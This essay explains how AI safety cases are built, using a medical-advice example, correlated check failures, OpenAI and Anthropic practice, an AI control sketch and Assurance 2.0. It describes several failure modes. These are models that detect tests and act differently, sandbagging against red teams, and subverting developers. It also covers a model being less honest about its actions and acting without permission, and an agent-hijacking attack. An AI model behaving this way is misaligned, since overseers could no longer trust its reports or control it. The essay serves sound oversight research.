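A safety case begins with a top claim, which states how safe the system is, for whom and in what use. Its writers divide this claim into subclaims that together imply it, and give evidence for each. They also list defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail, and must answer each one, change the argument, or accept the doubt as a remaining risk.

For the question of how often the assistant gives dangerous advice, the top claim might be:

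*When adults ask version 3 of the assistant general health questions in the company's app over the next three months, at most one reply in 10,000 will be dangerous.*

A reply counts as dangerous if following it would put the user at risk of serious injury. Suppose the developer draws 60,000 questions at random from last month's conversations and runs version 3 on them, and doctors flag none of the replies. The case might then look like this:

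| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply passes through a filter that blocks doses above listed limits | Proof about the surrounding software | The app's voice mode bypasses the filter |
| Doctors would flag at most 0.005% of replies to questions like last month's | None flagged among 60,000 | The sample left out some languages |
| Doctors flag at least half of all dangerous replies | Their results on replies with planted errors | The model's own errors are subtler |
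| The model answers users as it answers testers | Suppressing its internal signs of recognising a test doesn't change the results | It recognises tests in a way nobody has found |
| Users' questions will stay much the same | Records of past changes in use | A new drug becomes popular |

If a share $p$ of replies is dangerous and doctors flag a share $c$ of those, they flag a share $cp$ of all replies. The rule of three puts a 95% upper bound of $3/n$ on that share, so

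$$p \le \frac{3}{cn} = \frac{3}{0.5 \times 60{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

Only the doctors' results enter this calculation. The proof is still relevant because it shows that the filter, which was on during the developer's tests, will also be on for every user. Subject to the specification and modelling gaps, it also guarantees the listed dose limits for odd questions that the sample missed. The mechanistic finding supports the assumption that replies to testers are representative. If that assumption is false, the true rate could be far above the bound.

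### Why the pieces cannot simply be multiplied

Developers often use several checks for the same fault. Suppose an automated monitor and a human reviewer each miss 10% of dangerous replies. It is tempting to multiply these figures and conclude that only 1% get past both. But the correct formula is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{monitor misses}) \times P(\text{reviewer misses} \mid \text{monitor misses}).$$

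The last factor is 10% only if the checks are independent. If the reviewer misses exactly the replies that the monitor misses, that factor is 100%, and 10% of dangerous replies get through.

Checks can fail together even if neither influences the other. Suppose one dangerous reply in eight is subtle, and each check misses 80% of the subtle ones and none of the rest. Each still misses 10% overall. Together they miss 64% of the subtle replies, which is 8% of all dangerous replies and eight times what multiplication suggests. In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked out the general relationship for programs that separate teams had written for the same task. If $\theta$ is the probability that a check misses a particular fault, and both checks find the same faults difficult, then

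$$P(\text{both miss}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = \mathbb{E}[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

Multiplying the checks' miss rates leaves out the variance in how hard faults are to spot, which is above zero whenever some faults are harder to spot than others. Developers can do better by choosing checks with different weaknesses. A filter for doses and a doctor who asks whether the advice suits the patient probably miss fewer of the same faults than two language models trained on similar data.

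To measure the overlap, developers can give both checks the same 1,000 planted faults. About ten faults would get past both checks if they were independent, compared with about 80 for the checks in the example. The result is reliable only to the extent that the planted faults resemble real ones.

Multiplying probabilities as if they were independent does much less harm when an argument needs all its subclaims to be true than when it relies on redundant safeguards. If the developer is 95% confident in each of the five subclaims above, multiplying gives 77% confidence that all five are true. Without assuming independence, that confidence is still at least 75%, because the chance that at least one subclaim is false is at most five times 5%, or 25%. The error can be far larger for redundant safeguards. Three layers that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss one in a million if they were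 independent, but could miss one in a hundred if they all missed the same attacks.

Attackers also try to get through several layers at once. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The center's experts first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. They then combined the vulnerabilities with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the complete attack worked about half the time.

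### OpenAI's cases for training runs

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for an earlier decision, whether to train a model at all. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends that no frontier run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for doing tasks well) continue without structured safety documentation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment, so they wouldn't produce a case like the one for medical advice.

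Most of the proposed evidence comes from testing and monitoring. Developers would search the training tasks for any that reward cheating, track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and attack their own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run. The guidelines also set out procedures, which *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes in detail. Another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case, and the training team has to respond. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company must also have a plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem might invalidate the case.

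OpenAI had already been gathering some evidence of this kind. In August, it kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller ones to study models' behaviour and check its safeguards. This is sensible, but the larger run may produce behaviour that the smaller ones don't. OpenAI itself doubts that AI safety cases can match those of other industries, because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

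By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. It also described four layers of protection meant to reduce dependence on any single safeguard. During training, when OpenAI is less sure that a model is aligned, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. The attack on Hugging Face had shown that sandboxing alone was not enough.

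OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors that month. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will test over four months:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
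- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Of these four claims that support trusting a model, the second and third depend partly on the fourth. If a model could plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, testers would be more likely to miss its attempts, and a clean record would be weaker evidence. So even an assessor with good evidence for all four claims couldn't treat each as independent confirmation of the others.

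ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may receive source code, training data and saved versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information on security grounds and chooses which staff the assessor Apollo may speak to. The magazine, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, argues that this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive promised. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential supporting evidence, but Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

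### Anthropic's risk reports

In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for an imagined future model whose developers could not rule out that it could cause a catastrophe or undermine their monitoring. It later wrote its first misalignment safety case for a real model, which Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, describes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The safety case listed nine pathways by which a misaligned model might do serious harm. For each, it explained in a couple of pages how the evidence, including monitoring that ought to catch the model, implied a low risk. Bowman says that working with a real deployment exposed many constraints.

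This structure lets a reader disagree with the assessment of one pathway without rejecting the rest. But the overall conclusion also depends on the list including every important pathway, and evidence about the nine listed cannot establish that.

Anthropic gives some outsiders more freedom than OpenAI does. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR, which had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports, can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may publicly say whether it thinks the redactions were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity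 group SecureBio, for example, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Even so, the public cannot check everything that METR can. METR later reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as disclosing that the redactions included some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, so METR's independence is part of the evidence.

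### The UK AI Security Institute's sketches

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have mostly worked on what a convincing argument would look like. In *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues from the institute and Redwood Research considered how to show that an agent used internally by a company could not steal data even if it tried. In their proposal, a red team makes the agent attempt the theft against the company's safeguards. The argument depends on three claims: that the red team draws out the agent's full ability, that the safeguards work at least as well in deployment as in the tests, and that the developers extrapolate cautiously from the results.

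An argument of this kind doesn't depend on the agent's aims, which is useful because behaviour alone cannot show what they are. However, an agent that deliberately performed badly for the red team would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Outsiders can read every step of the sketch, but the agent is hypothetical, so they have no results to check. The institute also tests real systems, and has worked with OpenAI to attack the safeguards against biological misuse.

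### Confirmation bias and arguments written to fit a decision

People who write a safety case are trying to show that a system is safe, so they may overlook evidence that it isn't. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson made this objection in 2011 and recommended that engineers instead look for ways a system could be dangerous.

The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is the standard example. In 2006, the year after its safety case was finished, one caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had therefore missed serious hazards.

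AI companies face commercial pressure as well. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* carries a New York Times report on two OpenAI employees who warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that monitoring during tests was inadequate. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time. OpenAI says it takes such reports seriously. A safety case written under similar pressure could easily end up justifying a release date already chosen.

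Another complaint is that words like "low" are vague. One reader may take a low risk to mean one in a hundred and another to mean one in a million. Using numbers instead doesn't necessarily help. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed that proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments could give implausible results.

Lists of risks can also have gaps that nobody notices. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi praises OpenAI's training guidelines but doubts that meeting all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system.

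### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked for decades on the assurance of critical systems, developed a method called Assurance 2.0 that addresses several of these objections. People writing an assurance case must search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one. As far as possible, the subclaims must logically imply the claim above them, so that all the doubt lies in the evidence and stated assumptions, where a critic can find it. The writers should also be confident that no credible new information would change the decision. They may accept some remaining doubts, but they have to say which and why.

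Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend asking how well the evidence separates a true claim from a false one. Suppose researchers search a model's internal values for signs of deception and find none. If this happens with 95% of honest models and 80% of deceptive ones, the result favours honesty by a factor of only

$$\frac{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{honest})}{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{deceptive})} = \frac{0.95}{0.80} \approx 1.19.$$

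Someone who began with even odds would now be about 54% confident that the model is honest. If only 5% of deceptive models passed the search, the same person would be 95% confident. The two percentages are usually guesses, but guessing them shows when impressive-sounding evidence would have looked much the same if the claim were false. Multiplying the factors from two searches again requires that the searches don't fail on the same models.

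OpenAI's dissenting reports are also a way to look for defeaters. But a colleague who shares the authors' evidence, employer and deadline may also share their blind spots. An outside assessor is a better check on those errors, provided the company can't choose what the assessor sees.

Setting the standard in advance also makes it harder to shape an argument to suit a decision. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on industry-wide limits and demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding them (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is easy to calculate but doesn't measure safety, so developers would still have to show that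 their monitoring was good enough for a model at that level.

### Trusting a process that nobody can survey

These disputes rest on the philosophical question of whether people can be justified in relying on a computation they cannot follow. The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know every part of it that matters to whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know all those parts because of the kind of being they are. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, but the description fits a language model's billions of operations at least as well.

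In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued for computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing a result if the process behind it produces true results most of the time, even if nobody can inspect every step. They name four sources of evidence that a process is reliable: checking the program and comparing its results with known facts, testing whether the results survive small changes in the assumptions, the track record of similar work, and expert knowledge.

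Claude's 180 million lines of proof are a good example in support of this view. No person can read them all, but Rocq's kernel checked them, and it has a long track record, seldom changes, and applies the same rules whether or not anyone is observing it.

A language-model assistant has none of these advantages. A new model has no track record, and its predecessor's may be a poor substitute. For example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, the newer model was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission.

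However, OpenAI's tests did catch the problem, which suggests judging the reliability of the developer's assessment process rather than of each model. That process outlasts any one version and can build up a track record. OpenAI's record is mixed, since its evaluations caught the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra but missed those of the long-running model. The record is also incomplete, because it includes a missed failure only if someone later discovers it.

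Models that behave differently when assessed are a harder problem for reliabilism. Checking a forecast doesn't make the weather more predictable, so a forecaster's record is a fair guide to future forecasts. But if a model can detect when it is being tested, its test record may describe a different process from the one users rely on. Evidence of reliability then has to come from real use, or from safeguards that work whatever the model does.

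Each part of a safety case therefore needs its own argument for reliability. If the company replaces version 3 of the assistant with version 4 and leaves the filter unchanged, the proof about the filter still holds. The doctors' results on planted errors remain useful too, unless the new model makes subtler mistakes. But the developer has to repeat the 60,000 tests and the experiment on test recognition with version 4.
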